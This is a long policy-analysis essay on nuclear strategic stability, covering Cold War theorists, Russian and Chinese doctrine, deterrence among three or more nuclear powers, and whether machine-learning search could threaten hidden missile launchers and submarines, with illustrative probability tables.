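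Each side therefore has an interest in its enemy feeling safe. Schelling compared the superpowers to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he described protection against surprise attack as a form of military cooperation with potential enemies, one that a country could pursue without giving up its own defence policy.

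### Crises and arms races

Strategists divide strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. It is high when the threshold is close to 100% on both sides and neither side's precautions alarm the other. Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build more or different weapons in peacetime. It is high when neither side could gain much by building or has much to fear if the other builds. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, defines strategic stability as the absence of both pressures, but a measure that reduces one can increase the other.

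For example, Schelling observed that concern about surprise attack can favor higher limits on missile numbers, whereas an advocate of disarmament would normally want lower ones. Suppose that every missile carries one warhead with an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and that a country needs 50 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If both sides have 100, an attacker who fires one missile at each target leaves about 50, and a few hidden extras would take the victim below the minimum. If both sides have 400, the attacker has to fire three missiles at each target, 1,200 in all, to leave about 50. The higher limit is safer in a crisis because a little cheating would not make a successful first strike possible. It also allows each side to build 300 more missiles in full view of the other.

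The Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile on a mobile launcher, caused the same conflict in practice. American negotiators had suggested in the arms talks of the early 1970s that stable forces should be mobile, hard to destroy and limited in the weight they could carry. According to the historian Susan Colbourn, Soviet officials could point to those discussions when they aimed the SS-20 at Western Europe. A missile that can hide does not have to be fired in a hurry, so the SS-20 did well by the standard of crisis stability. But America's allies feared that the missile would separate their security from America's, and NATO answered with new missiles. Francis Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University who tells this story in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), calls the result the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

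### Gavin's case against a settled framework

People who say that AI will break the framework of strategic stability assume that strategists had one, which Gavin doubts. He begins with Schelling. In July 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening the Western position in Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised him on how to use nuclear weapons if the crisis led to fighting. Schelling wanted a few explosions to convince Moscow that the war could get out of hand, rather than to win battles. Gavin thinks he meant a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, who worked in Kennedy's Pentagon, later explained the problem with this idea. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until one side decided to launch a full first strike.

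That same year, Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which warned that military technology could trap both superpowers in an unwanted war and urged them to cooperate to reduce that danger. Gavin concludes that Schelling was recommending two opposite things at once, reducing the risk of losing control and exploiting it.

Wilson offers a way to reconcile the two, arguing that Schelling thought of a risky threat as a shock to a stable system. This reading fits one of Schelling's own images, a man who rocks a rowing boat until his companion agrees to row. Rocking makes sense only in a boat that usually rights itself. A strategist can therefore want a stable balance and occasionally disturb it without contradicting himself. As advice to a president, though, this works only if somebody knows how much disturbance the balance can withstand, and Nitze objected that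 nobody did.

Gavin's evidence about American policy is harder to explain away. The United States extended deterrence to its allies partly so that West Germany would not build nuclear weapons. To make the promise believable, it kept the option of using nuclear weapons first and looked for ways to destroy Soviet forces before they could reach American cities. In the terms used above, it tried to lower its own F, which is incompatible with crisis stability. Gavin says in *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, a Texas National Security Review podcast about the article, that American leaders accepted mutual vulnerability as policy only briefly, when Robert McNamara was secretary of defense in the 1960s. President Nixon signed the arms treaties of 1972, but declassified records show that he wanted superiority and did not believe the main argument for the treaties.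 After signing, the United States spent enormous sums on accurate new missiles suited to attacking Soviet forces.

Relations between the superpowers also didn't follow the military balance. They reached an understanding over Germany in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Washington would keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and Moscow would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. Relations broke down in the years after the 1972 treaties had supposedly secured stability. Gavin infers that political aims mattered more than the characteristics of the weapons, though he doesn't claim that stability caused the breakdown. Ellsberg's full formula is consistent with this inference, since a leader with a lot to lose by waiting has a lower threshold whatever the weapons are like.

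Gavin also thinks the founders worried about the wrong kind of war because they had misread history. The location of the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the Americans, but both governments had known for months that Washington's demands on Japan would probably lead to war. Most historians now attribute the First World War more to deliberate political choices than to railway timetables for mobilising armies. These cases are good evidence that fear of a surprise attack seldom starts a war by itself, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear war, because neither Japan in 1941 nor Germany in 1914 faced an enemy that could destroy it within half an hour.

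### Where the idea came from, and whom it served

Wilson, who has since written a book about stability, *Strange Stability*, traces the idea to Schelling's education, whereas many accounts treat it as a logical consequence of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s Schelling trained as an economist in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes and built models in which national income and spending adjust to each other until they settle. The model of two warning systems has the same form. It uses the same test for whether the risks settle that Schelling had used as a young economist, including a "multiplier" like the one Keynesians use to calculate the effect of extra government spending. Other scientists took the word from other fields. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser, got his idea of stability from engineering and cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems.

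Wilson also argues that strategists took up the word because it suited policies they already wanted. By September 1956, well over a year before Schelling wrote his paper, Wohlstetter's group at RAND, which the Air Force funded, was calling for better-protected bombers and faster take-offs. Schelling at that point knew almost nothing about how to protect a retaliatory force. Once he had supplied the concept, Wohlstetter and others could present their proposals as requirements of stable deterrence.

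The dates support Wilson on this, but they don't show that the proposals were bad. Unprotected bombers were a temptation to attack, whatever word the Air Force's advisers used. The more serious problem is that the word is so flexible. If Soviet officials can defend the SS-20 as stabilising and NATO can defend the missiles it deployed in response on similar grounds, calling a weapon stabilising settles very little.

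Schelling saw no such confusion. "We all knew what was meant by stability," he wrote in 2013. Greitens answers the critics more carefully. She accepts that the concept had tensions its users did not recognise, but argues that the belief in mutual destruction still shaped how the superpowers competed and communicated, and that they examined each new weapon closely for its effect on the nuclear balance. Gavin concedes part of this, saying that the idea arguably provided the intellectual basis for the treaties of 1972.

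Both sides are right because they describe different things. The concept gave officials a common set of questions to ask about a weapon and a basis for negotiating with Moscow, but it did not determine what the United States built or threatened to do. Except for a few years, the United States had no settled policy of living with mutual vulnerability, so AI can't overturn one. AI could still change the answers to the questions officials ask about weapons, or make it harder for rival governments to understand each other when they discuss them.

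### What Moscow and Beijing understand by it

The Americans and the Soviets often misunderstood each other even when computers were not involved. American strategists held that missile defences were destabilising. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first, so it would reduce F by more than S. If F fell from 60 to 30 and S only from 100 to 90, the threshold would drop from 60% to 33%. The Soviets found it bizarre that protecting one's own people could be a provocation, and they spent heavily on a system known in the West as Galosh. During the Middle East war of 1973, the Nixon administration also put American nuclear forces on alert to warn Moscow, but Gavin says in the Texas National Security Review podcast that, judging by Soviet records, Moscow did not pick up the message.

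Russian and American strategic thinking today differ even in their basic vocabulary. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what this means for AI. The Russian word usually translated as "deterrence", *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It covers both threatening a response and acting beforehand to limit what the other side can do, in peace and war. Its tools include diplomacy, information campaigns and conventional missiles as well as nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy document says that an enemy should remain uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Western strategists generally consider the situation more stable when each side knows what to expect from the other.

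Western analysts often miss these differences because they assume that Russians think as they do. Some have claimed, for instance, that Russia plans to exploit a gap in the American arsenal by using small nuclear weapons that the United States cannot answer in kind. Zatsepina cites two specialists on the Russian military, Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who find no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. In their reading, Russia expects the United States to hold back because Americans have less at stake in a war so far from home.

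Zatsepina argues that the effect of AI depends on the doctrine of the state that uses it. Developers of software that interprets an opponent's moves must decide what counts as a threat and what counts as restraint, and they will probably follow their own country's doctrine. Western software could then classify a Russian step meant to hold NATO back as preparation for an attack, and automation bias might lead hurried leaders to trust that assessment. Testing the software for faults would not reveal the problem, because it would be working as its designers intended.

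The earlier arithmetic suggests that such a misreading would do most harm in countries that could gain a lot by striking first because their opponents' forces are vulnerable. If software raised a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 10% to 30%, the estimate would pass a 20% threshold for striking first but stay well below a 60% one.

Zatsepina's evidence is about ideas and intentions, and she makes no claim about what Russia has installed. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wrote that AI should help analyse the situation when leaders consider using strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final decision. In December 2022, President Putin called for AI at every level of military decision-making. Human analysts made the misreadings that Zatsepina documents. Fast, opaque software would plausibly make such misreadings worse, but nobody has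 shown this.

Software might also correct some of them. Zatsepina mentions proposals to use AI to help leaders understand an opponent's motives and limits, but says the benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which are rare. That objection is strong against any system that two rivals would have to run together, but weaker against a tool that a Western government might use to check whether its own analysts are projecting American ideas onto Moscow. Such a tool would need good Russian sources and people who understand them, but not Russia's consent. On present evidence, AI puts more strain on the premise that each side can read the other's signals, but that premise was already weak in 1973.

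China poses a different problem for the American theory. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a small force while facing two much stronger nuclear powers. Gavin remarks that until quite recently China seemed relaxed about its weaker position, at least compared with Schelling and Wohlstetter. Its leaders apparently believed that a few surviving missiles would be enough to deter anybody, which is close to the view Wohlstetter had criticized Rovere for holding.

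China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Its leaders may have come to share Wohlstetter's worry about how many missiles would survive a first strike, or they may want their weapons to do more than deter a nuclear attack. If they are worried about survival, American software that searches for mobile launchers gives them another reason to build, but leaders with wider ambitions would probably keep building even if the United States gave up the software.

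## From two nuclear powers to several

Countries other than the United States also have to react to China's buildup. India builds part of its force with China in mind, Pakistan watches India, and Russia has to guess how the United States will respond to China. Schelling, Wohlstetter and Ellsberg reasoned mainly about two players. Much of what they wrote still applies to any two of today's nuclear powers considered alone, but some of it fails, even in theory, once a third is involved.

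### Nine arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a yearly count of nuclear weapons. The newest, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), estimates that the nine nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest were retired American, Russian and French weapons awaiting dismantlement.

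| Country | Deployed on missiles or at active bases | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

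Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the American estimate rests on official numbers, while several of the others are highly uncertain. For example, the figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on private remarks by American officials. The world total is still falling, but only because Washington and Moscow are dismantling old weapons. The estimated number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025, mostly because of a new estimate of Russia's short-range weapons.

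China's arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon put it in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2022 it also projected about 1,500 by 2035, but its last three reports omit that figure. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. Growth has since slowed. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 warheads in 2025, and El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* notes that China would have to build several times faster to meet the 2030 projection. Reaching 1,000 by the end of that year would take 76 new warheads a year.

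President Trump expects far more. In November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, he said China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. To match today's American stockpile by then, China would have to add about 308 warheads a year, roughly fifteen times as many as SIPRI estimates it added in 2025.

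### What a third player changes

Ellsberg's calculation compares a leader's expected loss from waiting with the loss from striking first. Suppose country A would lose 100 if an enemy struck first and 60 if A struck first. If A has two rivals, B and C, each with an independent 15% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (0.85 × 0.85), or about 28%, nearly twice the chance with one rival. But if A struck B, it would lose 60 for certain and still face C's 15% chance of attacking, probably with fewer weapons left to deter C.

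A third power therefore raises the overall chance of war without making a planned attack on any one rival more tempting. A may even be less willing to strike B if doing so would leave C unharmed. This changes if A believes that B and C will attack together, because A then faces something closer to a single, larger enemy.

In peacetime, a weapon meant for one rival causes trouble because all the others can see it too. Kristensen and Korda report that India is spending more on longer-range missiles that seem to be aimed at China, but Pakistan also has to count the extra warheads. The United States built its missile interceptors in Alaska to stop a few North Korean missiles, but to Chinese planners they look like a defence against whatever China has left after an American first strike. American silo missiles fired at North Korea would fly over Russia, where radar crews would have minutes to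 work out their target.

However, one nuclear power may welcome another's buildup. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes the Chinese buildup because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. With only two nuclear powers, there would be no third to welcome one side's gain.

### Why three countries cannot all match the other two

During the Cold War the superpowers could settle on rough equality. Suppose that three countries, A, B and C, each want at least as many weapons as the other two together, in case those two join forces. If the letters stand for the numbers of weapons, the conditions are:

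- A ≥ B + C
- B ≥ A + C
- C ≥ A + B

Adding the three conditions gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C), because each country's weapons appear once on the left and twice on the right, in the conditions of its two rivals. Subtracting A + B + C from both sides leaves 0 ≥ A + B + C. No country can have a negative number of weapons, so the conditions hold only if all three have none. For two countries, the conditions are A ≥ B and B ≥ A, which any two equal forces satisfy.

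Two countries with this ambition are enough to cause the problem. Adding the first two conditions gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, so C must be zero. If the United States and Russia each insisted on matching their two rivals combined, they could not both succeed while China had even one warhead. This would be true even if China had no such ambition. With the stockpiles of January 2026, the United States would need 5,020 warheads to match Russia's 4,400 and China's 620. Russia would then need 5,640, the United States 6,260, and so on, with each step adding China's 620.

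Governments also disagree about which countries' warheads to count. Moscow has argued that a new treaty should cover France and Britain. Russia's stockpile of 4,400 warheads is slightly larger than the combined 4,215 of the United States, Britain and France, but Russia has fewer deployed warheads, 1,796 to their 2,170. Washington can count China's warheads together with Russia's and conclude that the United States is outnumbered.

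The contradiction disappears if the three countries want something else. Suppose each wants to be sure of hitting each rival with 100 warheads, even after both rivals have attacked it together. It then needs 200 warheads that the attackers cannot find or destroy, for example on submarines. If H is the number of such warheads, the conditions are:

- H(A) ≥ 200
- H(B) ≥ 200
- H(C) ≥ 200

No country's condition depends on how many warheads the others have, so all three can meet their conditions at once, whether or not their arsenals are equal. Nine mutually hostile powers could in principle do the same, but each would need 800 surviving warheads, which would be expensive.

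This works only while the weapons stay hidden. If B relies on silos, the number of its weapons that survive an attack depends on how many warheads A can aim at them, so B may have to build more whenever A does. If B's weapons are on submarines hidden at sea, A can't target them by building more warheads. Counterforce is a harder case, because one country wants to be able to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons, while the rival needs enough of them to survive to retaliate. These aims are incompatible even with only two countries, and a third makes the competition more expensive.

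### Does the United States need a larger force?

The American debate about "two peers" is largely about which of these goals to pursue. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress argued in *America's Strategic Posture* that the size and make-up of the American force should account for combined aggression by Russia and China. It worried that if the United States were fighting one of them, the other might seize the chance to start a second war, and that American conventional forces might not be able to handle both.

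China's new silos are another argument for a larger American force. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) counts about 320 built since 2020. Aiming two American warheads at each would take 640, or 38% of the roughly 1,670 strategic warheads the United States has deployed. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) adds that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging how fast the Chinese force grows. It quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

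U.S. projections of China's arsenal have been too high as well as too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The Pentagon's 2020 report expected the stockpile to at least double within ten years, and by the Pentagon's own count it nearly doubled in two. Cotton is right about recent estimates, but they are not a reason to expect every future estimate to be too low.

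The United States could quickly deploy more warheads without building any missiles. It has 1,930 warheads in reserve, and half of its 400 silo missiles could carry up to three warheads each instead of one. New START, the treaty that limited such steps, expired in February 2026. American advocates of a larger force are pushing for these steps in response to China, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

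Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued the opposite in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*. Their case depends on judging the force by what it could still do after an attack, rather than by how many enemy weapons it could destroy. About 970 American warheads are deployed on submarines. If an attacker destroyed half of them in port, about 485 would be left, more than twice the 200 in the example above. Even the abandoned projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads is less than half the current American stockpile.

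A larger American force might also lead China to build a larger one. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always sized its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing material for them. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they worried that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. Zhang thinks the size of the buildup will depend heavily on what the United States builds.

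Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, gives a more political explanation. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that Chinese leaders believed their apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine American confidence in US dominance. If he is right, American restraint would do less to slow the buildup than Zhang suggests. The two explanations are compatible, since a force that cannot survive an attack also looks weak. Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy.

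The case for existing forces is stronger when it comes to China's silos. In 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of them, but nobody has shown publicly that those missiles carry warheads. China is also developing the ability to launch on warning, and its satellites can reportedly detect an American missile within 90 seconds of launch. In a war, many of the additional American warheads might therefore hit silos that had never held a missile or had just fired one. The commission's worry about two simultaneous wars is more serious, but it mainly concerns ships, aircraft and troops, and extra warheads on silo missiles would be a poor substitute for them.

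### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the bomb

Scholars were arguing about the effect of additional nuclear powers long before China's buildup. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that countries go to war when they expect to win with bearable losses. He thought leaders could easily misjudge this in a conventional war, but that even a reckless leader could see what losing a nuclear war would mean, and that a few warheads that survive an attack are enough to deter one. Waltz did not want nuclear weapons to spread quickly, but he preferred a slow spread to none.

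Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents in large organisations, answered Kenneth Waltz in a book they published together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). Sagan objected that nuclear weapons are in the hands of military organisations, which have their own habits and interests. He thought that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, that they may neglect protection against a first strike unless outsiders press them, and that complicated systems have accidents even when people are careful. The US Air Force, for example, left its bombers exposed in the 1950s until Wohlstetter's group at RAND pressed it to change. A new nuclear power under military rule might have no outside critics to do this.

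Waltz replied that small forces are easier to hide and guard than the vast arsenals of the superpowers, which had many accidents but no nuclear war. Both men cited India and Pakistan as evidence. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the dividing line in Kashmir near the town of Kargil. Waltz stressed that the fighting stayed limited, while Sagan stressed that nuclear weapons had not prevented it and that Pakistani officers had planned it believing the bomb would protect them from a large Indian response. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which confidence that nobody will start a nuclear war makes smaller attacks look safer.

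The pattern recurred in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions. Kristensen and Korda note that both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, as Waltz would have predicted. But Sagan would have worried about conventional attacks on such bases, because a commander who sees them under fire may think the other side is trying to destroy his country's nuclear weapons.

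Both men could be right about how often wars happen and still disagree about how much harm they do. Suppose two rivals without the bomb have a 2% chance each year of a major war that kills one million people. With the bomb, the chance falls to 0.5%, but some of those wars turn nuclear and kill 50 million.

| | Chance of war per year | Share of wars that turn nuclear | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
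| Without the bomb | 2% | none | 20,000 |
| With the bomb, escalation rare | 0.5% | 1 in 20 | 17,250 |
| With the bomb, escalation more common | 0.5% | 1 in 5 | 54,000 |

Nuclear weapons make war four times rarer in both of the lower rows, as Waltz expected, but in the last row they nearly triple the expected deaths. Whether they reduce expected deaths depends on the share of wars that would turn nuclear, and there have been too few crises between nuclear powers to estimate that share. The number of pairs of nuclear powers also matters. Two countries make one pair and nine make 36. Most of the 36 are not hostile, but each new power can add one or two that are.

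### Regional powers and their postures

Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who has written on nuclear command, wrote the best-known account of the multiplayer era, *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). He argues that countries now acquire the bomb for reasons unrelated to the Cold War, such as local rivalries and national pride. The United States and the Soviet Union learned to manage their rivalry through a series of frightening crises, but newer nuclear powers have to learn in regions where several governments make decisions independently. A clash between two of them can also draw in larger powers that did not choose it.

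Bracken defines the second nuclear age by who has the weapons, whereas Futter defines the third mostly by technology. The two periods overlap, so a more dangerous world after 2012 could support either explanation.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, objected that Waltz and many of his critics treated having the bomb as what matters. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), he studied China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, none of which could afford a superpower's arsenal. They chose among three postures.

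| Posture | What the country threatens | Narang's examples | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To reveal or use its weapons unless a stronger friend steps in | South Africa; Israel until about 1990; Pakistan in the late 1980s | A few weapons and a friend who can be alarmed |
| Assured retaliation | To strike back after a nuclear attack | China; India | Weapons that survive; tight central control |
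| Asymmetric escalation | To use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion | France; Pakistan since 1998 | Weapons ready for early use, perhaps with authority passed to officers in the field |

A country with a reliable protector can adopt the catalytic posture. Without one, a country that faces a stronger army next door tends towards asymmetric escalation. Countries under less pressure choose a posture based on their money and how much their leaders trust the armed forces. Narang found that asymmetric escalation was the only one of the three that clearly deterred conventional attacks. It also carries the most risk, because weapons that officers can fire quickly in a war are harder to guard against theft, accidents and a commander's mistakes.

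India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 fit this finding poorly, because Pakistan has the posture that is supposed to prevent them. They do not refute it, because Pakistan's nuclear threat is aimed mainly at a ground invasion, which India did not attempt. Postures also change. China and India have long kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles, but China is now loading missiles into silos, and India may have begun to send a few nuclear warheads to sea on a submarine. Decisions about AI in nuclear command will probably depend on posture too, because a state that plans to fire early has different needs from one that can wait.

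### Players without nuclear weapons

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on new technology, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) question whether strategic stability as its founders understood it is still possible. One reason they give is that the founders assumed two sides deterring each other, but cyberweapons, precise conventional missiles, space systems and AI are spreading to more states. A state without nuclear weapons may therefore be able to damage a nuclear power's forces.

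Ukraine has already used drones to attack Russia's strategic bombers. Russia had about 67 nuclear-capable bombers of this kind before 2025, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the attacks helped reduce the number to about 60. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The case supports Trinkunas and Lin's claim that deterrence no longer involves only nuclear powers. It also supports a more hopeful argument they present, that a country able to defend itself against a nuclear power with drones and missiles has less need for a bomb of its own. They add that defenders may learn to feed false data to the sensors that search for their weapons.

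Their claim is weaker as a description of the past, because nuclear deterrence was never purely bilateral. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons when China tested its first in 1964. After the border clashes of 1969, Moscow had to plan for war with China as well as with NATO, and in the arms talks of the early 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted British and French submarines taken into account. Strategists could treat the world as bilateral because the American and Soviet arsenals were far larger than the rest. The American and Russian arsenals still are, with 83% of the usable warheads, but the gap is narrowing.

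Most of the difficulties that come with additional nuclear powers would exist without machine learning. Three countries cannot each be as strong as the other two combined, whether they have 1950s bombers or the latest software. Interceptors built against North Korea would worry China, and Indian missiles built against China would worry Pakistan, whatever software guided them. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, well before modern AI. Better software could help a government keep track of eight foreign arsenals, or lead it to misread one of them. AI could also affect the parity problem, because the way out of it depends on hidden warheads staying hidden.

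## Survivable retaliatory forces and AI-assisted search

By the 1980s many analysts thought missiles on submarines and trucks were practically impossible to target because an attacker could not find them. That belief was sometimes wrong long before machine learning. AI would undermine it if it helped an attacker find nearly every launcher at the same time.

### Hiding and finding in the Cold War

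In the 1950s, most analysts at RAND assumed that the United States did not know where the Soviet Union kept its bombers. Their colleague Andrew Marshall had seen the intelligence and knew they were wrong. American officials had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and spy planes had photographed the airfields. The Soviets needed six to eight hours just to load the bombers. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that outside experts later made the same mistake about submarines and mobile missiles.

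Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so submarines from the western Soviet Union had to sail through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain into the Atlantic to threaten American cities. The US Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. This creates a layer where sound travels slowest. Sound bends back towards this layer from above and below, so a submarine's noise can travel hundreds of miles along it with little loss of clarity.

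SOSUS gave only a submarine's rough position, so aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched the area. An attack submarine could secretly follow a Soviet missile submarine, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970, American submarines collided at least three times with submarines they were following. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* says that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

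Long and Green quote the physicist Richard Garwin, who called it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long, because the other side would find countermeasures. The Soviet Union eventually did, with quieter submarines and missiles that could reach the United States from Arctic waters near home. But for several years, its submarine force, which many experts considered safe, was probably in serious danger.

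The record on land is more mixed. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles even though it controlled the air. Long and Green claim that American intelligence did better at finding Soviet mobile missiles, partly by intercepting signals. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked, since an attacker has to do more than find the launchers.

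### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensing

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear forces are getting harder to protect by either hardening or hiding them. They argue that better accuracy threatens silos, while better sensors threaten mobile forces. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. At those rates, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 but only about 20 in 2017. Two warheads per silo would have left about two in 2017, assuming each warhead's chance of failure was independent of the other's.

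They have no comparable number for mobile forces, but they point to better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and to faster ways of getting the data to commanders. They add that arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, leaving an attacker fewer targets, and they advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further arsenal cuts. They expect the strongest countries to keep survivable forces and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

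Their silo figures are for an attack on missiles that don't move. Leitenberg (2026), a researcher at the University of Maryland, warns that nobody can simply say there "is" or "is not" a counterforce capability. It depends on how many hardened targets there are, how accurate and powerful the attacker's weapons are, whether the attacker has already been hit, and whether the defender launches on warning.

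### What machine learning adds to the search

Machine learning helps with search work that used to need many analysts. Satellites and drones take far more pictures than people can inspect, and software can pick out the few that might show a launcher. It can also combine evidence that is weak on its own, such as a blurred radar image and a short radio transmission from the same valley. It can predict launchers' movements, because their crews follow routines and heavy trucks cannot use every road. At sea, the US Navy's Task Force Ocean tried to build large sets of ocean data and train software on them to track submarines better than people do.

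AI-assisted search does not make a missile arrive sooner. During a missile's half-hour flight, a launcher driving at 60 km/h could move up to 30 km in any direction, and the attacker has to cover that whole area. If one warhead can destroy a launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square kilometres.

| Time from sighting to impact | How far the launcher can drive | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
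|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | At least 100 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | At least 12 |
| 2 minutes | 2 km | 13 km² | 1 |

The area the missile truck could have reached grows with the square of the delay between sighting and strike, so tripling the delay requires about nine times as many warheads. Predicting the truck's route would help, since it cannot drive through a lake or forest. But for a distant attacker, the delay usually matters more than the quality of the photograph.

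Horowitz makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. An attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at once, pass their positions to the weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. He expects an attacker to hesitate because so much could go wrong.

He is also doubtful about underwater drones. To follow a submarine, a drone would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but it is small and carries little power. It would also have trouble reporting what it found, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but monitoring them would still take so many sensors that the searcher would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI.

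These obstacles are smaller between neighbours. South Korea already plans to attack North Korean missiles with conventional weapons, and its missiles have only a short distance to fly. A 2026 article from the Modern War Institute at West Point considers what would happen in a Korean crisis if the South had much better AI for tracking and targeting. North Korea has a small arsenal and a powerful neighbour, so it has more to fear from such software than Russia does.

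### How many launchers would survive

Suppose an attacker finds 90% of the launchers and destroys 90% of those it finds. Each launcher then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of being destroyed. If the defender has 100 launchers, an average of 19 survive. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.81 to the power of 100, which is less than one in a billion.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
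|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 19 | Less than one in a billion |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The second row assumes a perfect search with the same weapons as before. The attacker would still fail to destroy about ten of the 100 launchers. It might fire two warheads at each launcher to raise the chance of destroying it to 0.99, but it would still be more likely than not to leave at least one intact. A 90% chance of destroying all 100 requires a failure rate of about one in a thousand per launcher. If there were only ten launchers, a rate of about one in a hundred would be enough.

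This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false. All the trucks in a force may use the same radio network, and all the submarines of one class may make the same telltale noise. An attacker who discovers such a weakness endangers the whole force at once. In each of the three cases below, a given launcher still has an 81% chance of being destroyed.

| How the launchers' fates are related | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
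|---|---|---|
| Each is independent of the others | 19 | Less than one in a billion |
| A 10% chance that the attacker knows a weakness that exposes them all | 19 | About 9% |
| The attack destroys either all of them or none | 19 | 81% |

In the middle case, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.999 if it knows the weakness and 0.789 if it does not. The average is the same as before, but the risk of losing every launcher rises from almost zero to one in eleven. A government that calculates only the average could badly overestimate its safety. Having different kinds of launcher provides some protection, because a flaw that exposes the trucks will probably not expose the submarines.

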